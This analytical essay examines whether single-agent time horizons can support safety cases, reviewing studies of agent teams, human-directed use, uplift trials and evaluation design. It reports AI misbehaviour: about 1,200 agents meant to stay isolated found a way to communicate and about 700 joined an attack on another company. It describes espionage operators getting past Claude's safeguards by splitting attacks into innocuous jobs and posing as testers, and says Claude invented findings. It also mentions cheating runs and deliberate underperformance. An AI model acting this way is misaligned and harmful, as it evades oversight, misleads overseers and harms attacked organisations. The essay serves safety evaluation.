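Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. The teams' advantage was largest on tasks where single agents did worst. On the mathematical proof, an agent working alone scored 3.5 out of 100 on average. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19, and the best of ten teams scored 55.

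Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ·a

where a is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for 100, so each further attempt adds less. On a task about classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 should therefore score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The predicted advantage is 13%, and the measured one was 17%. The model is less accurate when scores are far from normal, but it correctly predicted which method would win on nine of the 12 tasks.

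Evaluators who run a model many times and keep the best result could mistake a levelling-off in scores for the model's limit. Fifty separate agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 did, but teams built from the same model would score considerably higher.

Having agents work together also helped more than giving one agent more time. On the network task, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours, also a total of 12 agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points. METR similarly found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from tokens beyond the first five million. A single agent soon stops benefiting from a larger budget, while a group can keep benefiting for longer.

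On all four tasks, a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64. Members copied each other's best solutions, which helped small teams but left large ones with too few different ideas. Putting one agent in charge also made teams worse on the three tasks with usable results, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Cursor, by contrast, found that a group of equal agents failed and that adding planners fixed the problem. The kind of work may explain the difference. Cursor's agents were building a browser, which has thousands of parts that have to fit together, while each member of the other teams could attempt the whole problem.

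On one task, a cybersecurity exercise with a 16-step scale of progress, single agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.4. Wang and colleagues noted that evaluations of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do. They also acknowledged that choosing the best team would be a separate problem without an automatic scorer, and that they had varied session length on only one task.

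### What different ways of organising a group add

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a lead agent could give work to others. In each of the main test's 200 tasks, the agents had to recreate a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than a single agent, but cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer. The researchers didn't match the budgets, so some of the gain may have come from spending more.

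Helpers were most valuable before coding began, when each could explore a different part of the program's behaviour. A lead agent that delegated only this stage did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Cheap models were useful for exploring, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than one strong agent alone. Exploring an unfamiliar system's behaviour therefore seems easy to divide among agents, while fitting the results together seems to depend on the strongest agent.

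In the study by Samway and colleagues, using groups of agents helped most on easy tasks, which is evidence against the composition objection. If groups mainly extended the horizon, they should help most on tasks that one agent can't do. Wang and colleagues did find that groups helped most on those tasks, but their agents could look up their score at any time. In the Samway study, the final tests were hidden, and the agents had to work out for themselves what to compare. The studies differ in other ways too, so this may not fully explain the conflicting results.

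In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of splitting a task and of checking and repairing the final result. They used one model, GLM-5.2, on 104 everyday tasks, such as collecting evidence online and turning it into a report. The model scored 0.771 out of 1 with neither method, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with both. Using both nearly doubled the average running time, from 28 minutes to 54.

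Splitting without checks made no difference in the calculation with a constant failure rate, but it helped here, probably because an agent working through one long session tends to forget early requirements. The combined gain from splitting and checking was still small compared with the calculation's jump from one in a million to 92%. The tasks were much closer to the model's ability to begin with. The checker, a language model, had no reliable test to run and looked only at the finished product, so it couldn't stop early errors from affecting later work.

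Two other systems address the objection that nobody can plan a long task in advance. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that waits for the results of one part before dividing up the parts that depend on it. It did 2.5 percentage points better than another team-based system on difficult web research and 4.7 points better on chemistry problems. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets helpers pause mid-job and ask the coordinator for a different task, more tools or a larger budget. This improved success by 9.1% on average over the strongest alternative on three sets of long tasks. A composite system therefore doesn't need a complete plan at the start. However, these improvements over other ways of organising agents are modest, and they don't show how much longer a task the system can finish.

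Some groups of agents mainly save time. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested AI agents that controlled many robot arms at once. In the same number of hours, three kinds of group each completed 22 or 23 tasks, while a single agent completed 14. With the largest sets of arms, a single agent took a median of 22 hours per task, and a group with a hierarchy took 5.5 hours. That speed matters in itself for automated AI research.

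Groups may also be more consistent. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compared a team with a single agent over 20 runs of the same search problem. The team reached the target every time and the single agent 16 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The median search time was nearly the same. If teams are more consistent, a developer should be careful about relying on a single model's short 80% horizon, because a group might extend the horizon most at high reliability levels.

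Coordination also takes more work as a group grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and that every agent added beyond that made the others less efficient. This limits what a group can do on a small budget, but not what someone with a large budget can do, since they could run many small groups, as Wang and colleagues did.

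### No time horizon for a group

No published study appears to have compared a group's time horizon with that of one of its members at equal cost, which is the measurement needed to test the bridging premise. METR has studied how different scaffolds affect an agent's horizon, but it doesn't seem to have published a figure for a group.

The results of Wang and colleagues don't establish a time horizon, because nobody can convert their scores into hours. A 27% higher score could reflect a slightly longer horizon or a much longer one.

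*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. It says that one of the field's most important unsolved measurement problems is determining how much of this ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. It also reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, and that the scaffold is often the limiting factor. If so, a horizon measured with one scaffold is a poor upper limit on the length of task the model can complete, even without a second agent.

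Comparing a group with a single agent at equal cost would show how much coordination itself adds. The bridging premise also has to hold for larger budgets, because people who want to cause harm can spend more than one agent would cost. If one agent soon stops benefiting from more computation and a group doesn't, the group's advantage will grow with the budget. A developer that finds no advantage at a small budget can't assume there would be none at a budget a hundred times larger.

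The length of task a model can sustain is hardest to measure for the strongest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its older tasks, and any group of instances that can sustain longer tasks than its individual members would be even further beyond that range.

### A group that nobody planned

The clearest evidence about a harmful task comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked another company. During a test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents divided up the work, and some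 sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators judged that the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, probably would not have. They based this on records of the agents' work, not on a controlled comparison, and the group also failed at some of its main aims. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended and the attack had produced little of use, so the group may have depended on a few members more than one would expect from its size.

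Nobody had designed this composite system or given it a scaffold, so a developer that tests only the systems it intends to build would not have tested this one.

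## Systems in which people supply the long-range direction

People direct most long projects done with AI, although no one directed the agents that attacked another company in July 2026. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic reported that 99.9% of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, last less than about 42 minutes. Claude stops to ask for feedback, and users interrupt it. METR measures time horizons without any human interaction, so they don't describe how people mostly use these models.

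### A plan, a check and a rescue

A person directing a model can give it a plan, check its results, and rescue it when it gets stuck.

A plan divides the work into jobs short enough for the model. The person can change the plan as results come in, so nobody has to be able to write all of it at the start. In METR's debugging example, a programmer who remembers why the earlier repairs failed can read the result of the eleventh repair before writing the instructions for the twelfth.

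People can also check many things that have no automatic test, such as whether a report answers the question. If the model fails at a piece of the task every time it tries, a person can rescue it by doing that piece, finding a way around it, or giving the model a hint.

A little human time may be enough to get a long job done. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a 40-hour job and a model with a two-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, two of the 40 one-hour pieces are too hard for the model, so no number of instances could finish the job alone. A skilled person spends two hours on the plan and five minutes checking each attempt, misses 1% of wrong results, and takes over a piece after five failures. On average, this person spends about four and a half hours checking the 38 ordinary pieces, just under an hour checking failed attempts at the two hard ones, and two hours doing those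 two by hand. The total is a little over nine hours, and the job has about a 77% chance of success. The two-hour horizon no longer limits the job, because the model only has to complete one hour of work at a time.

The result depends heavily on the person. If the person's checks miss 25% of wrong results instead of 1%, the chance of success falls to about one in 750. A beginner might also be unable to write the plan or do the hard pieces.

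The need for human time also limits speed. By METR's 1/r rule, a 40-hour job that needs nine hours of human time can go at most about 4.3 times as fast.

### When human help counts against the argument

Whether an inability argument has to cover a human director depends on the threat model.

Misuse always involves a person with harmful aims, who can supply the long-range direction from the start. That person has every reason to plan the task, check the model's work and step in when it fails. A developer that tests only the model therefore leaves out part of the system described in its own threat model.

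Human help also always matters when the risk is faster AI research, because the company's researchers already direct the models and the harm comes from the pace of progress, whoever does the work. A model that can't run a research project could still help the people who run such projects work much faster.

An AI system seeking power on its own starts without human helpers, so its short horizon limits what it can do unless it can get people to help by hiring, persuading or deceiving them. How much they could add depends on what they know. A contractor who believes the job is ordinary work could write some code or sign a lease, and could report whether that piece succeeded. But the contractor couldn't direct the whole campaign without knowing its aim, so the AI would still have to supply the long-range plan. Someone who shared the aim could supply the plan too, and the case would then look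 much like misuse.

A developer arguing that its model can't replicate on its own therefore needs a reason to think that the model couldn't recruit someone willing to direct it. The model's failure at long software tasks isn't a good reason, because persuading a person might take only a few conversations.

### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of misuse under human direction. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and judged that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

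The operators built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing stolen passwords, and gave them to separate instances. Each job looked legitimate by itself. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software kept track of each attack and combined results across sessions, so a campaign could stop and resume over several days.

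People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points. They approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It also gives times for two stages:

| Stage | Claude's time | Operator's time |
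|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the operator's shorter time corresponds to Claude's shorter time, and the longer to the longer, the operator was active for about 3–6% as long as Claude. The higher figure of 10–20% may include work such as setting up campaigns, though Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

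The operators also had to check results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This group had people to do the checking, so the errors added work but didn't prevent some intrusions from succeeding.

Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's share on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but published neither the calculation nor the data. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so any work the group did by other means would lower the AI's true share. Cybersecurity critics were sceptical of the account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

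Anthropic also did not estimate how long the same intrusions would take human experts, so nobody can work out how far the operators extended Claude's horizon. The case does show that attackers were already using this arrangement in 2025, when METR had just put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it by triggering Anthropic's detection systems. Such monitoring supports a control argument but not a claim of inability.

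### Experienced developers with and without AI

To find out how much Claude helped, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who don't, because even an exact figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't measure that.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial that found a 19% slowdown. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

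The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%.

The tasks took an average of two hours, but the developers knew the code well. A newcomer would have needed much longer, and by METR's ratio a typical task might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. The developer and model together were therefore finishing work far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, but the developer could have finished it alone, and usually sooner. So a person and a model can have a long horizon together even if the model contributes nothing.

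METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

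METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

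Those missing tasks matter most to an inability argument. Cutting a job from 20 hours to two is the kind of gain the composition objection predicts, and developers had a strong incentive to keep such jobs out of the trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. An AI developer can therefore no longer cite the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current tools, but the follow-up doesn't provide a usable upper limit to replace it.

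### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience and almost none of the skill their task required. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

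The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and blocked them from asking other people for help. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded at this about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

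The trial can't rule out a large benefit, so a developer that needs an upper bound can't treat it as proof of no effect. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At the top of that range, AI would raise the internet group's rate from 6.6% to about 15%.

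The participants' difficulties also show how much success depends on who directs the work. The novices could supply labor and time, but they had to rely largely on the model for the plan. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA). Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to spot incorrect answers or ask the right follow-up questions. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

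The trial left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, so success would not have shown that someone could do the whole job. But its participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built around the models.

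### Faster research at Anthropic

The largest measured effect comes from inside an AI company, where skilled people work with the newest models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

In the conclusions that Zvi quotes, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

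METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the figure is right, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate.

Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the doubling seems to have come from people and AI working together, with people still supplying much of the direction.

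Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers direct and review Claude's code instead of typing it themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, each produced eight times as many lines a day as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

In July, a researcher at METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold increase in code might mean for a researcher's whole output. Suppose that coding took a share β of the researcher's time before AI, and that AI multiplies the amount of code by M. A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives an overall gain of

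M^β

The gain is 2.83 when M is 8 and β is one half. This is much smaller than 8 because the formula assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other half of the work. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. All these figures assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which may be false if AI writes longer code to do the same thing.

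In informal polls, staff gave much higher estimates, of up to a 12-fold speedup with the latest model. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The developers in Becker's study had also badly misjudged their own speed.

The public has to take much of METR's assessment on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The remaining evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow,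 which would make any later pace look fast.

Even a much smaller speedup would undermine one way of arguing for inability. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. By October, METR believed substantial acceleration was happening, mainly through AI assistance.

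Anthropic's current policy avoids this gap by setting a threshold for the whole company's rate of progress. The company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

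Catastrophic risk can still be low after a model crosses the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Twice the rate of progress is also far less than the tenfold speedup of researchers that METR considered in 2025. A developer might still be able to argue that its models can't cause a speedup that large, but it can't infer this from their inability to do research on their own.

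### Why the effects differ so much

AI slowed down one group of experts, made little measurable difference to novices' completion rates, and probably helped to double the pace of research at Anthropic. The people, the work and the models all differed, so no one factor can explain the contrast. METR's two developer trials come closest to isolating the effect of newer models, because ten people took part in both, but the pay and the choice of tasks changed along with the tools.

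A simple calculation suggests how the factors interact. Suppose that someone could do a job alone in time d. It takes this person time c to instruct the model and check one attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the person keeps trying until the model succeeds, AI saves time only when

c / p < d

Suppose a job takes a person two hours alone, and each attempt to do it with a model takes 40 minutes of their time. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, getting the job done with it takes an average of 133 minutes, 11% longer than working alone. If it succeeds 50% of the time, the average falls to 80 minutes, one-third less than working alone. A moderately better model can therefore turn a slowdown into a large time saving.

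The developers Becker studied knew their projects so well that d was small, so AI could save them little time. For novices facing a task they can't do at all, d is effectively infinite, so even unreliable help could be valuable. But the formula assumes accurate checks, and novices may not be able to make them. The people who gain most should be those who can quickly judge a result that would take them a long time to produce. Engineers reviewing code at Anthropic and professional hackers working on many networks at once both fit that description.

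So we can't assume that a null result for novices also holds for trained biologists, or that a slowdown measured with the tools of early 2025 also holds for those of late 2026. The most dangerous user may be someone skilled enough to catch the model's mistakes but not to do the work alone. None of these trials specifically recruited people at that skill level.

### Whose ability is it?

A developer could reply that a harm directed by a person reflects the person's ability, not the system's. On this view, the spies carried out the espionage campaign with Claude as their tool, so the campaign doesn't refute the claim that the model itself can't sustain a long attack.

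The reply may be right about who deserves the blame. But a safety case is about risk, and a system isn't safe if giving it to people makes catastrophe much more likely. Uplift studies address this with a counterfactual comparison:

uplift = P(harm with the AI system) − P(harm without it)

The people and their aims are the same in both terms, but in the second they have the best other tools available. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the second term came from the group that had only the internet.

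By this standard, the reply is sometimes correct. Becker's developers could do their tasks without AI, so their success with it did not show that the model had a dangerous ability. But suppose a person alone has a 1% chance of causing some harm, the model alone has a 1% chance, and together they have a 40% chance. The person supplies the direction, but without the model the chance falls from 40% to 1%, so attributing the result to the person's ability would hide nearly all of the danger.

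The share of the work an AI system does is a poor guide to uplift. A system might do 90% of a job and add little because the group could easily have hired people to do that part, or it might do only the 10% that nobody in the group could manage and make the job possible. Anthropic's figure of 80–90% therefore doesn't establish how much Claude helped the spies. A well-resourced state group could presumably have broken into some of these networks anyway, and Claude may mainly have let it attack more targets with the same staff. Measuring that uplift would require an estimate of how many attacks the group could have run without AI, which Anthropic doesn't give. Anthropic expects less experienced groups could now carry out attacks of this kind. That would be a much greater uplift, but the campaign wasn't a test of this, because its operators were professionals.

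The measured uplift can also depend on which alternative tools the comparison group has. Hong and colleagues let the AI group use models from three companies and gave the comparison group none, so they measured the models' combined effect. A developer that compared its own model with its rivals' might find almost no uplift. Each rival could find the same, even if the models together had made the harm much easier. Such a result may be a fair reason to think that one more release adds little risk, but it isn't evidence that the model is incapable.

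For AI research, the counterfactual is the pace the company would have reached without AI. METR had to estimate this from Anthropic's past because it can't be observed directly. Faster progress leaves less time for oversight, whether or not the ideas came from the staff.

The reply is hardest to defend when an AI system recruits people to help it. These people might never have done anything harmful if the system had not hired or deceived them. Their work would then be part of what the system can do, just as hired labour is part of what a company can do.

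## What the evaluations would have to include

To keep the inability argument, a developer has to replace the bridging premise with evidence from direct tests of composite systems, then allow for the systems it didn't test. The revised argument has five steps.

| Step | Claim | Main evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case covers every system that people in the threat model could build from the model before the case expires | A list of who has access, and to which tools, other models and budgets | A system forms that nobody listed |
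| Threat tasks | The harm takes at least a stated length of expert work, and the test tasks divide at least as easily as the real one | Timed human work and expert attempts to divide it | The harm has a shorter or more divisible route |
| Composite tests | The best composite system has a horizon no more than a stated multiple of the single agent's | Results from four kinds of setup over a range of budgets | Success was still rising when testing stopped |
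| Elicitation | The testers got about as much from the model as the people in the threat model could | Records of what the testers tried, with independent review | Someone has a better method, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| Margin and expiry | The horizon stays below the threshold until a stated date | Growth trends, error estimates and monitoring | Growth speeds up |

### Which system the case covers

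Clymer and colleagues apply a safety case to a whole macrosystem over a deployment window, the period after which evaluators have to reassess it. They count the macrosystem as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of its AI systems, even if humans misused those systems. A developer therefore can't leave out a composite system just because a user assembled it or another company's model did part of the work.

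The developer first considers each subsystem acting alone. If each of n subsystems has an independent chance p of causing the harm, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of a million instances has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, even if they never cooperate. Clymer and colleagues call this model naive, mainly because a developer who catches one failed attempt can shut down or restrict the other instances. But that reply relies on catching the attempt, so it belongs in an argument about monitoring. For an inability argument to work, p must be small enough to keep the total risk low across the number of copies people will actually run.

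The developer then considers subsystems acting together. Clymer and colleagues suggest listing the harmful strategies that are easier for a group, such as launching many attacks at once before anyone can respond, or pooling insights about a weapon. The developer estimates whether the group could carry them out, and then whether it would. An inability argument must show that the group could not carry them out, because the second estimate concerns its inclinations.

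For large groups, Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how work quality changes as the number of systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They consider the usual tests impractical at that scale because evaluators would struggle to train a thousand systems to coordinate. The systems might also hide their abilities as the group grows, though Clymer and colleagues think checking a random sample of outputs would expose egregious cases.

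The list of systems can still be incomplete. The agents that attacked another company in July 2026 formed a group, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. A developer should therefore list every channel through which instances could exchange information, including channels it didn't intend them to use.

### Choosing the threat tasks

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest threat models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. If a system can't carry those out, it probably can't carry out harder ones. For a composite system, though, the easiest task may not be the shortest. A thousand instances might manage a 400-hour search through code but fail at a 40-hour repair in which each step depends on the last. For each threat task, the developer needs to know the total expert time, the length of the longest part that can't be usefully divided, how reliably intermediate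 results can be checked, and the consequences of a failed attempt.

A composite system has no single time horizon. If evaluators measured its horizon on tasks that are hard to divide, they would underestimate what it could do when the harmful work is easy to divide.

Developers can't safely test the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require similar skills. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Most such exercises test one or two steps of an attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute built to test a whole attack. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

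Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly on, and that scores on separate tasks may not show what happens when someone combines the skills. They recommend that outsiders validate the tasks. Clymer and colleagues go further, proposing that an independent team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Evaluators would weigh it against the developer's safety case. The idea came partly from the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British military aircraft. In a dispute about composition, the independent team would try to find a composite system that the developer missed.

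The threshold has to be well below the length of the harmful task. If the task takes 160 hours and a system has a 50% horizon of just under 160 hours, the system succeeds almost half the time. The table shows, for each of the three curves used earlier, how short the horizon must be to keep the chance of success on one attempt to 1%.

| Assumed curve | Longest acceptable horizon for a 160-hour harm | Length of harm for which a 160-hour horizon would be acceptable |
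|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 24 hours | About 1,100 hours |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 7 hours | About 3,800 hours |
| METR's formula (β = 1) | 1.6 hours | About 15,800 hours |

The last figure is about eight years of full-time work. All of these numbers come from extending the curves far beyond the data, and they differ by a factor of 15. A developer who sets a threshold therefore has to defend both the choice of curve and the estimate of how long the harm takes. A 1% chance is also a very loose standard for a catastrophe.

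### Four setups on the same tasks

The developer should run every setup on the same tasks, so that differences in the results come from the setup.

Testing starts with one agent that has tools and can keep notes. METR runs such an agent six times on each task, then checks whether it had enough tokens and whether it cheated. In METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14. Reviewers would have to check many more records for a composite system, because a cheating instance might pass a false result to others.

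The developer then gives the tasks to groups of instances with a coordinator and a checker. It should try several group sizes and structures, since in experiments with agent teams the best structure has depended on the task. Each group should have the checks that would be available in the real task. The test exaggerates what agents could do in work that nobody can check if they can consult the benchmark's own scorer, and it understates what an attacker could do with a program that confirms each software flaw if they have no checks. Evaluators should also measure how many wrong results pass the checks.

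That error rate provides a rough test of the whole result. By the earlier calculation, a composite system's horizon is at most about the agent's horizon divided by the fraction of wrong results that the checker accepts. An agent with a four-hour horizon could reach 160 hours only if the checker accepted at most 2.5% of wrong results. If the best available checker accepts 10%, the limit is 40 hours. The calculation ignores later repairs, so a system could exceed this limit, but a measured horizon far from it would need an explanation.

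Next, the developer brings in other companies' models wherever they might do part of the job better or accept a request its own model refuses. It should also run the same system without its own model. If the results are the same, releasing the model adds little to that risk. A new model from another company can change either result, so the developer has to repeat this test more often than the others.

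Finally, the evaluations would have to include people directing the system. Goemans and colleagues distinguish human uplift experiments, in which people work with the model through conversation, from automated tests of an agent, with or without an evaluator's help. They note that a technically skilled attacker might build an agent that can do more than the attacker could by talking to the model. The most informative test would therefore give people the strongest composite system from the earlier tests, not just a chat window.

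The developer has to state how skilled these people are and compare them with similar people who have other tools. The uplift studies suggest testing at least novices, experts, and people who can judge the work but couldn't do it alone. Evidence from such tests is scarce. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR study of how efficiently AI improves a small language model's training. METR measured AI only when it worked alone. It expected that people who used AI wisely could do better than either people or AI alone, but thought the controlled experiment needed to test this would be hard to organise.

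### Success against spending

A result for any of these setups means little unless the budget is also reported. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting success against spending. If success is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the setup can achieve.

AISI ran its cybersecurity tasks with different token limits. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with ten million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14, with each model working as a single agent. A developer that measured its agent under a low token limit and then multiplied the result to allow for teamwork would be starting from a figure that was far too low.

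Small token budgets reduce success most on long tasks. AISI compared 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 of its own and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, or somewhat more slowly. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

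Evaluators could easily mistake the effect of too small a token budget for a lack of ability. If an agent fails with one million tokens, then five million, then ten million, its success rate appears to have levelled off at zero, but all three budgets may be too small for any agent to finish the task. To tell the difference, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as its budget grows.

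AISI limits agents to a low budget of 2.5 million tokens in the tests it uses to track progress, because otherwise the latest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Only six tasks in these tests take a person eight hours or more. The limit makes it possible to compare models, but a horizon measured under it can't support the claim that a model is unable to do something.

For some work, evaluators may not find a budget at which performance levels off. AISI tested seven models on its two simulated networks and found that progress rose steadily with each multiplication of the budget, without levelling off between ten million and 100 million tokens. METR, by contrast, had found only modest gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beyond five million tokens. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget large enough for last year's model may be too small for this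 year's. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, and less where feedback is weak or absent.

If the curve keeps rising, the developer can continue testing up to the largest budget that anyone in the threat model could afford. The developer then has to state that budget in the scope of the safety case. The limit would be different for a lone criminal and a state agency, and the same person can buy more each year as prices fall.

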